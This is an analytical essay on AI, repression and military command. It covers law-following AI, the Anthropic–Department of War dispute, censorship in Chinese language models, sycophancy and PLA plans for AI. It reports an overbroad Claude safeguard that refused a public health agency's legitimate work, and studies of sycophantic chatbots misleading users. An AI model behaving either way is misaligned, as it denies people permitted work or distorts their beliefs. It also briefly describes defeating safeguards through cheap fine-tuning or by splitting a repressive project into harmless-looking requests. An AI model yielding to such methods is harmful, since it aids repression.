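AI could also take over the soldier's role as a check on power. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes that designers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their user and indifferent to the law. Forethought makes a similar recommendation and adds that orders to military AI should pass through several officials or need several approvals, possibly with a judge able to veto them, so that no one person controls enough machines for a coup.

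Law is an imperfect substitute for conscience. Many repressive orders are legal where rulers write the laws, and a law-following machine in Leipzig might have fired where a militiaman stayed at home. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may both claim to have the law on their side, and the machine would have to choose between them or stop working. Law-following AI therefore offers the most protection when courts are still independent and a ruler is trying to break clear rules, as in many coups. Davidson and colleagues note, however, that today's military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators to judge whether they are legal, and that commanders may not want a weapon that could refuse their orders.

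Someone with enough access can also easily undo refusal training. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, removed much of it from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. The model is old and suppliers have since improved their defences, but a state that holds its own copy of a model can retrain it without asking the supplier.

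Testing whether a model would help with repression is also hard because a repressive project can be split into requests that look harmless. The model might be asked to sort messages about a picnic, then to match names to addresses, then to plan a route for six vans. A delivery company might make similar requests. A model that refuses to "crush a protest" may do all three tasks, so that refusal is weak evidence of safety. Forethought suggests keeping logs and reviewing them later, since some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions, but the reviewer would have to be someone outside the ruler's control.

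### A supplier that set limits

Several of these ideas came before judges in Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's language model, Claude, since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the terms for the department's use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

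In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The surveillance argument challenges "all lawful uses" as a safeguard, because it implies that some dangerous uses are lawful. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called it existentially important to use AI to defend democracies and accepted that the department makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the department's terms.

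The department denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to letting a company set the limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and said that the company had demanded a role in approving operations. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit.

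On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. On the morning the letter arrived, Michael was still emailing Amodei about draft terms and wrote that they were "very close".

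Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. She also found that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter Claude or shut it down once the department had installed it. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce its two limits. If an official had used Claude to search through Americans' messages, the company would probably not have known or been able to stop him.

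This makes the company a much weaker check than a soldier. It could refuse before signing the contract, but not on the night of the operation. In principle, the government could also easily go around it. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns. Unlike with the 50 teams, each additional supplier makes it less likely that refusals will stop the government. If any one of three suppliers will do, and each refuses independently with a probability of 50%, the government is left without AI only 12.5% of the time. In practice, replacing Claude took longer than Hegseth's remark suggests. The military kept using it to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

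On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held its motives irrelevant. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after installation. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

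It also counted past refusals against the company. Judge Lin's order describes one from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The safeguard was too broad and blocked a public health agency's legitimate work. Such mistakes give governments a fair reason to distrust software that can refuse.

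Thayer (2026) had made the department's case a month earlier in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argued that a supplier creates uncertainty for the armed forces if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. That is a reasonable worry for a general in the middle of a battle, but it applies equally to law-following AI, since a model that might refuse an unlawful order might also misjudge a lawful one. If the ruling stands, a company that builds such refusals into its models could lose its defence business for doing so. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

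On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argued that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

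Two days after the government's filing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. In remarks reproduced by Freedom Bunker, he complained that the company's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two limits described in Judge Lin's order. He also said the department was not using Claude for war.

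## How repression corrupts what rulers and their AI systems know

Even a ruler with obedient AI systems has to find out what is happening in his country. The misinformed-ruler route assumes that repression makes this harder and that AI doesn't fix it. Political scientists have argued the first point for decades. The second is newer, and most of the evidence for it comes from censorship software and chatbots rather than from decisions to go to war.

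### What people hide from a ruler

In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma, in which the more people fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they think. A ruler who jails his critics hears less criticism, but he can't tell whether everyone else is content or just frightened. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) argues that repression can leave an autocrat less secure because he knows less about discontent. The published version (2025) describes his resulting choice between sending out security forces against a threat that may not exist and keeping them in barracks at the risk of missing a real one.

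When people are afraid to voice their real political opinions, some keep quiet and others profess opinions they do not hold. The economist Timur Kuran calls the second response preference falsification. A shopkeeper might, for example, hang the ruler's portrait in his window to avoid trouble. An analyst might notice a missing portrait, but one hung out of fear looks the same as one hung out of loyalty.

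Kuran used the idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. Imagine ten people who all want the ruler gone. One will protest alone. Two will join once they see two others protesting, and the other seven need to see three, four, five and so on up to nine. Only the first person protests, because nobody else will join just one. Now suppose that one of the two people who needed to see two protesters becomes slightly angrier and will join just one. That makes two protesters, which brings in a third, then a fourth, until all ten are in the street. In either case, cameras could have shown the ruler only one protester the day before.

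### What AI learns from a frightened society

Every government needs to know whether its policies work. Farrell and colleagues point out that democracies learn this from elections, opposition parties and the press, while autocrats have relied on substitutes such as petitions and secret opinion surveys. Machine learning looks like a better substitute because a ruler can use it to search posts and complaints for signs of what people want without letting anyone vote or speak freely.

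Software can learn only from what people reveal. Suppose that 40% of the population opposes the ruler (these numbers are invented). If 10% of these opponents hide their views, software that counts stated opinions will report 36% opposed. If 80% hide them, it will report 8%. The ruler can't work out the true figure from this because he doesn't know how many opponents are hiding. The same 8% would appear if only 10% of the population opposed him and 20% of them hid their views.

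The trend in reported opposition can mislead the ruler even more than its level. If opposition grows from 40% to 60% while a crackdown raises the share who hide it from 80% to 90%, the reported figure falls from 8% to 6%. The ruler would conclude that the crackdown was working, even though opposition had grown by half. Collecting more posts would not help, because frightened people would still hide their views, and a larger sample would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

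Farrell and colleagues also expect that when a government acts on the software's output, it will distort the data it collects next. Suppose two districts have the same number of dissidents, but last year the police made 60 arrests in the first and 40 in the second because they patrolled the first more heavily. Software trained on these arrests will rate the first district as more dangerous. If commanders split their patrols 60 to 40 to match, and arrests are proportional to patrols, next year's figures will be 60 and 40 again, which will seem to confirm the rating. If they send 80% of patrols to the first district, the figures will be 80 and 20, which makes the error larger.

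Deleting complaints has a similar effect. When software removes posts about a bad hospital, the people who wrote them may give up, and the next version of the software will learn from data that contains no criticism of the hospital. Biased software also harms people in democracies, but they can protest or go to court with some chance of success. Farrell and colleagues argue that an autocracy's leaders often can't see the bias because they share the assumptions behind it.

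Officials distort information as well. Suppose that reports of faulty equipment pass through five levels of command, and each level passes on 80% of the faults reported to it. About a third (0.8⁵) would reach the top. This could happen without anyone telling an outright lie, if each officer dropped one fault in five as too minor to report. Software trained on the reports that reach the ruler would estimate that equipment fails about a third as often as it does. If every level passed on 95%, about 77% of faults would reach the top.

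After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an internet-based disease-reporting system to keep its rulers informed of outbreaks. According to Farrell and colleagues, officials in Wuhan did not use it in the early days of COVID-19. They punished the doctor who first reported a SARS-like illness and kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over.

### Why repression leads rulers to choose worse advisers

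A ruler also decides who advises him, and repression may lead him to choose badly. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, explain this with a mathematical model of what they call "degenerate autocracy". Its players are a dictator, an adviser and an opponent who wants the dictator's job. Simplified a little, each round goes as follows:

1. The dictator appoints an adviser of whatever competence he likes.
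2. An opponent appears. This is certain if the dictator spared his last rival, and less than certain if he had him executed.
3. The dictator is either vulnerable or safe. He doesn't know which, but the adviser gets a clue. The clue is right with probability θ, which runs from 0.5 for an adviser who is guessing to 1 for one who is never wrong.
4. The adviser learns what reward the opponent would give him for treachery, and then tells the dictator the truth or lies.
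5. The dictator chooses a safe policy, which is costly, or a risky one, which is free. He falls only if he is vulnerable and chose the risky policy.
6. The winner decides whether to execute the loser or let him live and perhaps return.

An adviser who sees danger can report it and collect his wage, *w*. He can also tell the dictator that all is well, which earns him a reward, *R*, if the dictator falls and a punishment, π, if the dictator survives. If *q* is the probability that a dictator is vulnerable in any round, the adviser will lie when

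*R* > *w* + [(1 − *q*)(1 − θ) / (*q*θ)] × (*w* + π)

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.2, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 4. A mediocre adviser, with θ at 0.6, who sees signs of danger can be only 27% sure that the dictator really is vulnerable. If he switched sides he would probably be caught, so he would do it only for a reward above 14.3. A capable adviser, with θ at 0.9, can be 69% sure and would switch sides for anything above 3.2. Because competence makes treachery safer, a dictator who fears treachery has a reason to avoid competent people.

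How much he fears it depends on what he stands to lose. In the model, a leader who has executed rivals must expect to be executed if he falls, because his return would endanger whoever replaces him. He therefore chooses a less competent adviser, which makes wrong decisions more likely. There is always an equilibrium (a pattern in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour) where every winner executes the loser. Under some conditions there is also an equilibrium without executions, in which advisers are at least as competent and usually more so. Egorov and Sonin note that regimes that spared the loser have existed, as in nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held power more than once.

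In the model's equilibria with repression, more effective repression leads dictators to choose less competent advisers, because a ruler who expects a longer and quieter time in power has more to lose. More effective repression also narrows the conditions under which rivals can safely spare each other. The model does not cover AI, but the result about advisers applies directly. If AI surveillance stops challengers from emerging, as the Chinese evidence on protests suggests it might, that success could worsen the advice the ruler gets.

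Getting from this model to war requires a further assumption. The dictator accepts a less competent adviser because that makes his own overthrow less likely in any given struggle. The extra errors in the formal model are therefore false alarms, which lead him to take precautions he doesn't need. Egorov and Sonin write that fatal mistakes also become more likely, but this depends on an assumption outside the equations, that people chosen for loyalty will also give poor advice on matters such as foreign policy. The assumption is plausible, but they say that their paper offers no theory of war.

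The paper's evidence is also less rigorous than its mathematics. Egorov and Sonin list disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward and Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, which brought down General Leopoldo Galtieri, but a list of failures cannot show how often repressive rulers choose well. The paper also cites statistical studies in which autocrats pursue worse policies towards the end of their rule. It addresses an apparent counterexample, Francisco Franco, who appointed capable economic reformers in Spain in the late 1950s, after nearly two decades in power. Repression had fallen sharply by then, and the model predicts better appointments when repression is lower.

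### Tests of AI trained under censorship

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tests whether repression makes AI worse at political tasks. Yang describes an "authoritarian data problem" that arises when people censor themselves, because the data then contain fewer examples of the speech that the government wants its software to recognise.

In the experiment Farrell describes, Yang took ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used. He then studied how well AI could learn to censor from such data. Its accuracy fell as repression increased and was lowest in political crises, when people post things they had never dared to write. Adding more posts from Chinese platforms barely improved accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter,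 where users could speak freely, improved it considerably.

An autocrat can repair only some of the damage with data from freer countries, because the coded language that people use on Weibo or WeChat may look nothing like a post on Twitter (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). People also keep changing how they talk. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes Chinese citizens moving from public posts to private chats, so the public data no longer includes the people who have something to hide.

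Yang's results are more informative about censors than about rulers, because a censorship program that fails in a crisis leaves angry posts online, where a leader can read them to gauge the public mood. The experiment supports the narrower claim that repression deprives AI of the examples it needs to recognise political anger. It doesn't test whether leaders believe the software, or whether AI would misjudge an enemy.

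The problem also spreads to other countries. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), by Yang and Margaret Roberts, argues that autocracies gain from the open data of democracies, while democracies end up training AI on text that repression has tainted. Yang's *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024) reports that Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia backed by the Chinese government, had more than 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. When Yang asked ChatGPT why Mao was a great leader, it gave more praise in Chinese than in English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (2025), by Amed and Knockel, warns that models trained on state-censored text are more likely to produce answers that agree with the state.

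Governments can also distort models directly. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require it to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese models and five foreign ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The models dated from 2023 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

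When the questions were asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, while no foreign model refused more than 3%. ChatGLM refused the least of the Chinese models, and its developers had released the tested version before the rules took effect. DeepSeek, the newest Chinese model in the test, refused about 36% and gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Users who get a refusal at least know that something is missing, but an official who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt this answer.

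To find out where the distortion came from, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. All the models refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on less sensitive subjects. This suggests that companies' compliance with the rules matters more than the censored text in the training data, although a comparison of existing models cannot prove what caused the differences.

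The source of the distortion affects how easily rulers could correct it. A government could lift the restrictions for its own analysts, who might then use a model that discusses dissidents freely. It could not so easily recover opinions that people never wrote down. If Pan and Xu's reading is right, much of the distortion in these models comes from the restrictions, and a government could remove it for its own use if some official were willing to ask for an uncensored model.

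Even analysts who stick with ordinary models would be fine most of the time. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview with Pan and Roberts, both say that Chinese models perform very well on tasks unrelated to politics. But the models can fail when politics comes up unexpectedly. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan a trip to the Great Wall when it deleted the whole conversation, apparently because Mao had been mentioned. Roberts has found that it refuses to work with some Chinese legal documents or makes mistakes with them. Intelligence analysts would run into political subjects far more often than someone planning a trip.

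### Chatbots that agree too readily

An AI adviser may mislead a ruler even if nobody has censored it. Many chatbots tend to endorse whatever the user already believes, which researchers call sycophancy. This is dangerous because it can make a ruler too confident. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that a neighbouring country would surrender quickly if he attacked. He raises five separate points for this view, and his adviser agrees with every one. He assumes that the adviser would agree with each point 80% of the time if the neighbour would surrender and 40% of the time if it would fight, so each agreement doubles the odds. After five agreements the odds are 32 to 1, and he is about 97% sure. But if the adviser would agree 80% of the time either way, its answers give him no information, and he should still be at 50%.

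The ruler in this example was wrong about his adviser. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. It presents a mathematical model of a chatbot user who updates his beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Even this user could become dangerously confident in a false belief, partly because of the chatbot's sycophancy. The effect persisted when the researchers stopped the chatbot from inventing false claims, because it could still mislead the user by choosing which true statements to mention. It also persisted when they told the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic.

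Chandra and colleagues use equations and simulations to model ordinary chatbot users, not heads of state. A president has intelligence agencies, ministers and foreign newspapers, any of which could interrupt the spiral. He would have less protection if he had already filled those agencies with people chosen for their loyalty. The chatbot might then seem to offer an independent second opinion while repeating the view he and his ministers started with.

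A chatbot is easier to test than a frightened minister. An aide could ask it for the case that the neighbour will surrender, then ask in a new conversation for the case that it will fight. If the chatbot endorses both with equal confidence, its agreement is not evidence for either. A minister asked both questions would try to work out which answer the ruler wanted. The test still depends on someone being willing to run it and show the ruler the result.

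### Getting round frightened people

A serious objection is that a ruler who can't trust what people tell him could use satellites, sensors and secret polls instead. Roberts makes part of this case in Truex's interview, arguing that machines might spare a government from relying on human agents whose interests differ from its own. In Egorov and Sonin's terms, the opposition can't win software over with a reward, so the ruler could have the most capable adviser available without fearing treachery, as long as he trusts the people who build and maintain the software.

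The objection is strongest for physical facts that someone can check later. Software can count the ships in a harbour or the vehicles at a depot from satellite images. A sensor in an engine can report overheating straight to headquarters, so the ruler learns of nearly every fault the sensor can detect, rather than the third or so that would reach him through five levels of command. AI can also catch false statistics by comparing sources. If a province reports that its factories doubled their output while its electricity use stayed flat, somebody is probably lying. In these cases, AI could well give a repressive ruler a truer picture than his officials would.

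Machine monitoring works less well when officials can change what the machines measure. Farrell and colleagues describe how some Chinese officials met their targets for reducing rural poverty by moving people from their homes into urban apartments, where they later fell back into poverty. A satellite would have correctly recorded the empty villages and full apartment blocks, but the conclusion that poverty had fallen would still have been wrong. Xi Jinping, China's leader, later acknowledged flaws in the campaign and questioned the use of uniform numerical targets.

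Reading reports before superiors can edit them has the same weakness. In the five-level example, software that reads the lowest level's reports would find 80% of the faults, far more than the third that reach the top. But officers would soon learn that headquarters was reading every word. If the lowest level then reported only 30% of the faults, the ruler would know slightly less than before.

Opinions are harder still to learn, although rulers have some good methods. A pollster can ask people to toss a coin in private, answer "yes, I oppose the government" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell from a single "yes" what that person thinks, but the pollster can estimate from the total how many people are opposed. If 40% are opposed, about 70% will say yes, because the 50% who tossed heads are joined by 40% of the other half. If 8% are opposed, about 54%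 will say yes. This works only if people believe that the police can't see the coin, and a government that has put cameras everywhere will struggle to convince them.

Rulers can also deliberately let some of the truth come out. A 2013 study mentioned by Farrell and colleagues speculated that China was slow to delete some online complaints because its leaders found them useful. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* argues that a ruler can use partly competitive elections to learn how much discontent there is while controlling what gets revealed. Better information may also allow him to repress more. An earlier version, by Gehlbach and Luo (2022), argues that the dilemma disappears for a ruler who can adjust punishments finely enough to produce whatever level of self-censorship he wants. Few rulers have such control, because local police and officials decide many of the punishments themselves.

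Rulers and their AI systems can partly infer opinions from behaviour such as desertion, emigration and bank runs, which can be counted without asking people what they think. But such behaviour tends to reveal discontent only once people have begun to act on it. A soldier who has never missed a roll call may still refuse to fire on a crowd or advance under fire, and he may not know this himself until the order comes.

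A ruler's repression silences his own citizens and soldiers, so it can leave him badly wrong about whether they will fight or put up with a long war. It doesn't silence people in a free country that he is thinking of attacking. They argue in public, answer pollsters honestly and criticise their own army, and AI could read all of it. Ukrainians were speaking freely before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, yet the Kremlin still seems to have misjudged their morale. Advisers who feared to contradict their leader, or software they had set up to agree with him, could explain a mistake like that more easily than censored data at home could.

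## Why a government that distrusts its officers may rely on AI for command

A ruler who suspects his generals of lying may also doubt that they would fight well or obey him in a war. Software that can plan operations and pass on orders might seem to solve both problems. Most writers on the subject discuss China, where the armed forces answer to the Communist Party, which has recently removed most of the high command.

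The PLA's goal is what it calls intelligentized warfare, in which AI is central to sensing, decision-making, unmanned weapons and efforts to influence the enemy's thinking. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains that Chinese leaders see it as the last of three stages of modernization. Mechanization gives the army modern weapons, informatization connects them and collects their data, and intelligentization uses AI to make sense of the data and speed up decisions. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) notes that the PLA has published no official guidance on how such a war would work.

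Many armies want AI for these purposes. China's leaders may have three further reasons to rely on it heavily: their officers lack combat experience, they do not trust those officers, and they may believe that methods of shaping opinion at home will work on an enemy.

### Officers who have never fought

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, so very few of its serving officers have commanded troops in battle. The PLA also has a low opinion of their judgment. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make their own operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) finds that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for such weaknesses.

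AI would help with some of these weaknesses more than others. Wang and colleagues consider current software well suited to finding and classifying targets, but less suited to deciding what to do in a confused battle. It could therefore help an officer who can't read a situation, but would be least useful during surprises, when an officer who can't handle them most needs help.

AI could also give officers more practice. Nouwens explains that better simulations would both train troops who have never fought and produce data for a future AI "command brain". Training in a simulator is not overdependence in itself, since pilots do it everywhere. But nobody can check a simulated war over Taiwan against a real one, the way engineers can check a flight simulator against a real aircraft.

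### Officers the party does not trust

AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that on 28 August 2026 China removed Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state Central Military Commission, its highest military command body. Zhang had been second-in-command to Xi Jinping, and Liu had headed the joint staff. Of the commission's seven members in 2022, only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, who oversees military discipline, remain.

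The party expelled both men in September. Berliner Zeitung's *Xi Jinping* reports that in October the party's Central Committee, a body of several hundred senior officials, met and confirmed 33 expulsions, including those of 16 military figures. Only 74% of the committee's members attended, the lowest share since Mao's time, according to an analyst's calculation in NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). At the same meeting, the committee promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top governing body.

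The purges also reach well below the top. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) cites a count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, of more than 100 senior officers affected between 2022 and February 2026. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that by August new generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many other senior posts.

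China's state news agency said the two generals' corruption cases involved "exceptionally large sums of money", according to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026). Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that the authorities also accused Zhang Youxia of disloyalty and forming factions. Outsiders can't verify these claims, but even false charges would suggest that Xi no longer trusted the men he had chosen.

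Nouwens suggested that the PLA's leaders might turn to AI command if corruption in the senior ranks continued. The purges are some evidence that it has, but they don't show that the leaders have chosen AI command as a remedy.

AI command might appeal to China's leaders because a disloyal general can delay an order, send false reports or plot with other generals. Software could send orders from Beijing directly to units, record who carried them out and compare officers' reports with sensor data. It would do much less about corruption. If an officer took a bribe to accept faulty missiles, better command software would not fix them, and contracts for the software would create new opportunities for bribes.

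The documents give more evidence that the PLA is adopting AI because it doubts its officers' competence than because it doubts their loyalty. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 Chinese articles and found none specifically about making military AI "politically reliable". One might expect such articles if loyalty were a main reason for adopting AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PLA may assume its AI is already in line with the party. The subject could also be too sensitive to publish on.

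The purges may increase reliance on AI even if nobody plans it. Zhang Youxia and Liu had both fought against Vietnam, so their removal left the high command with even less combat experience. Their successors also have a personal reason to follow approved software. If an operation fails, an officer who did what the system recommended can defend himself more easily than one who overruled it.

### Confidence in shaping opinion

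The PLA also plans to use AI for cognitive warfare, which means influencing what enemy leaders, soldiers and citizens believe and decide. Takagi argues in *New Tech, New Concepts* that controlling the enemy's will is the core idea of intelligentized warfare, and that American analysts have mostly overlooked it. He describes a scenario by the Chinese strategist Pang Hongliang in which a tiny robot, perhaps disguised as an animal, slips into a leader's room and threatens him or his family, while false news prepares the public to accept his change of policy. The scenario comes from Pang's book, not an official plan, but Pang was writing about intelligentized warfare 15 years before the government adopted the term in 2019.

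The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay suggests that China's experience of manipulating opinion at home could help it do the same abroad. Some of the tools are similar. Probasco and colleagues found one PLA request for a system to make deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) from a library of material in at least ten languages, and another for portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet.

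But success at home would be a poor test of whether these tools persuade anyone. If fear of arrest silenced critics in Tibet, a propaganda official would be tempted to credit his campaign for their silence. People in Taiwan can criticise Beijing without fearing its police and can read independent news, so a method that relied on fear and censorship would probably fail there.

Takagi identifies another reason for overconfidence. A conventional invasion of Taiwan would be difficult and could bring in the United States, so a theory of how to win without one solves a political problem for China's leaders. He warns that they may have overestimated the theory for this reason. None of this proves that they expect Taiwan to give in, but if they did, their planners might build that expectation into their software.

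### How politics could enter a simulation

Suppose PLA staff officers build a simulation of a landing on Taiwan. They have to enter how many ships are ready, how well the troops will fight, whether the United States will intervene and how long the Taiwanese will resist. The units themselves report how many ships are ready. Estimates of how well the troops will fight have to come mainly from exercises, whose results affect commanders' careers. The last two inputs are political judgments, and an officer who predicted years of popular resistance would contradict the party's claim that only a small group of separatists stands in the way of unification.

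Small distortions in these inputs can add up to a large error. In an invented example, a landing force wins seven of its ten exercises, but its commanders leave two of the three defeats out of their reports. The records then show seven wins and one defeat, so the success rate appears to be 87.5% when it is really 70%. If the invasion requires three such successes in a row, its chances are

honest records: 0.7³ ≈ 0.34

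filtered records: 0.875³ ≈ 0.67

Now suppose the plan also requires the United States to stay out, and the staff enter a 90% chance of this although they privately believe it is 50%. The simulation will give the invasion a 60% chance of success, while honest inputs would give 17%.

An AI planner could make the problem worse by searching through thousands of plans for the one that scores best in a simulation. If the simulation exaggerates how quickly the army can unload ships, for example, the highest-scoring plans will tend to be those that rely most on fast unloading. The planner's recommendation would then depend on the army's false beliefs.

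Some PLA authors hope that AI can learn war without human experience, as the program AlphaZero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. But AlphaZero practised under the exact rules of Go, while people have to write the rules of a simulated war. A lack of real data adds to this problem. Wang and colleagues report that Chinese researchers propose filling the gaps with artificial data, which would carry the assumptions of whoever designed the program that produced it.

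Politics could also affect the advice. Wang and colleagues note that Chinese regulators have introduced penalties for AI output that defames the PLA or damages its image. A planning assistant built on a commercial model that complies with such rules might be less likely to predict a PLA defeat. Staff officers could also run several simulations and show their superiors only the encouraging ones.

Many of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues describe are for software to find ships, submarines and satellites. Politics is less likely to distort such software. To check a simulation, a distrustful leader could have two rival staffs build separate versions and explain any differences between them. But if both staffs feared the leader, they might make the same mistakes.

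The Foreign Policy Research Institute essay applies the idea of political filtering to Chinese military AI. It describes something that could plausibly go wrong, but gives no evidence that it has. It includes no measurements, and it doesn't identify a PLA system that learned from filtered reports or compare a system's forecasts with what happened.

The essay also claimed in March 2025 that AI struggles to improvise and could not adjust in real time to unexpected tactics. As a general claim, this is out of date, because by autumn 2026 the leading AI agents could work through long, unfamiliar computer tasks and change their approach when the first one failed. Battle is harder because an enemy jams signals, destroys sensors and plants false information. Wang and colleagues judged the systems of late 2025 too brittle for full tactical autonomy, although capable of handling clear-cut targeting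 decisions. That judgment is about a year old, but success at computer tasks doesn't show how well a newer model would command troops under fire.

The essay's warning about communications is more convincing, since even an excellent planner in Beijing can't direct a unit it can't reach. Better AI also wouldn't remove the danger of filtering, because someone would still have to pass on its unwelcome findings.

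The essay recommends that the United States and its allies feed false indicators to Chinese AI systems, which could increase the risk of war. Signs of strength might deter an attack, but signs of weakness, or data that merely confused the models, could add to the false confidence the essay warns about.

### What Chinese military writers say about the risks

The PLA's own writers do not express blind trust in AI. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read all of the roughly 370 military theory articles published in 2023 by the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper. He found that 132 discussed military AI and that 40 dealt with its use in decisions, more than dealt with unmanned weapons (27), cognitive warfare (14) or battlefield awareness (10).

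Some authors expect AI to take over command in three phases. At first, a commander asks a language model about similar past battles. Later, the model drafts a whole operational plan from the commander's guidance. In the final phase, AI dominates decisions from planning to combat. They think AI could surpass most commanders partly because it scores highly in American law and biology exams. This is weak evidence, because exam questions have known answers and nobody is trying to deceive the candidate.

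Takagi also found that the authors know the dangers. They write that unmanned weapons could escape control, biased training data could cause malfunctions, and machines could strike first without anyone intending it. They also warn that operations could move faster than political leaders can decide, causing a crisis to escalate when nobody wants it to. Several insist that people will always be the decisive factor in war.

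The writers press ahead despite the risks because they believe AI will create a new form of war in which many present difficulties will no longer matter. Knowing the risks does little to protect planners who expect progress to remove them. The newspaper's discussion compares these difficulties to the horse manure that once covered London's streets, which disappeared when cars replaced horses. Takagi compares this belief in AI to earlier theories that one new weapon could win a war by itself.

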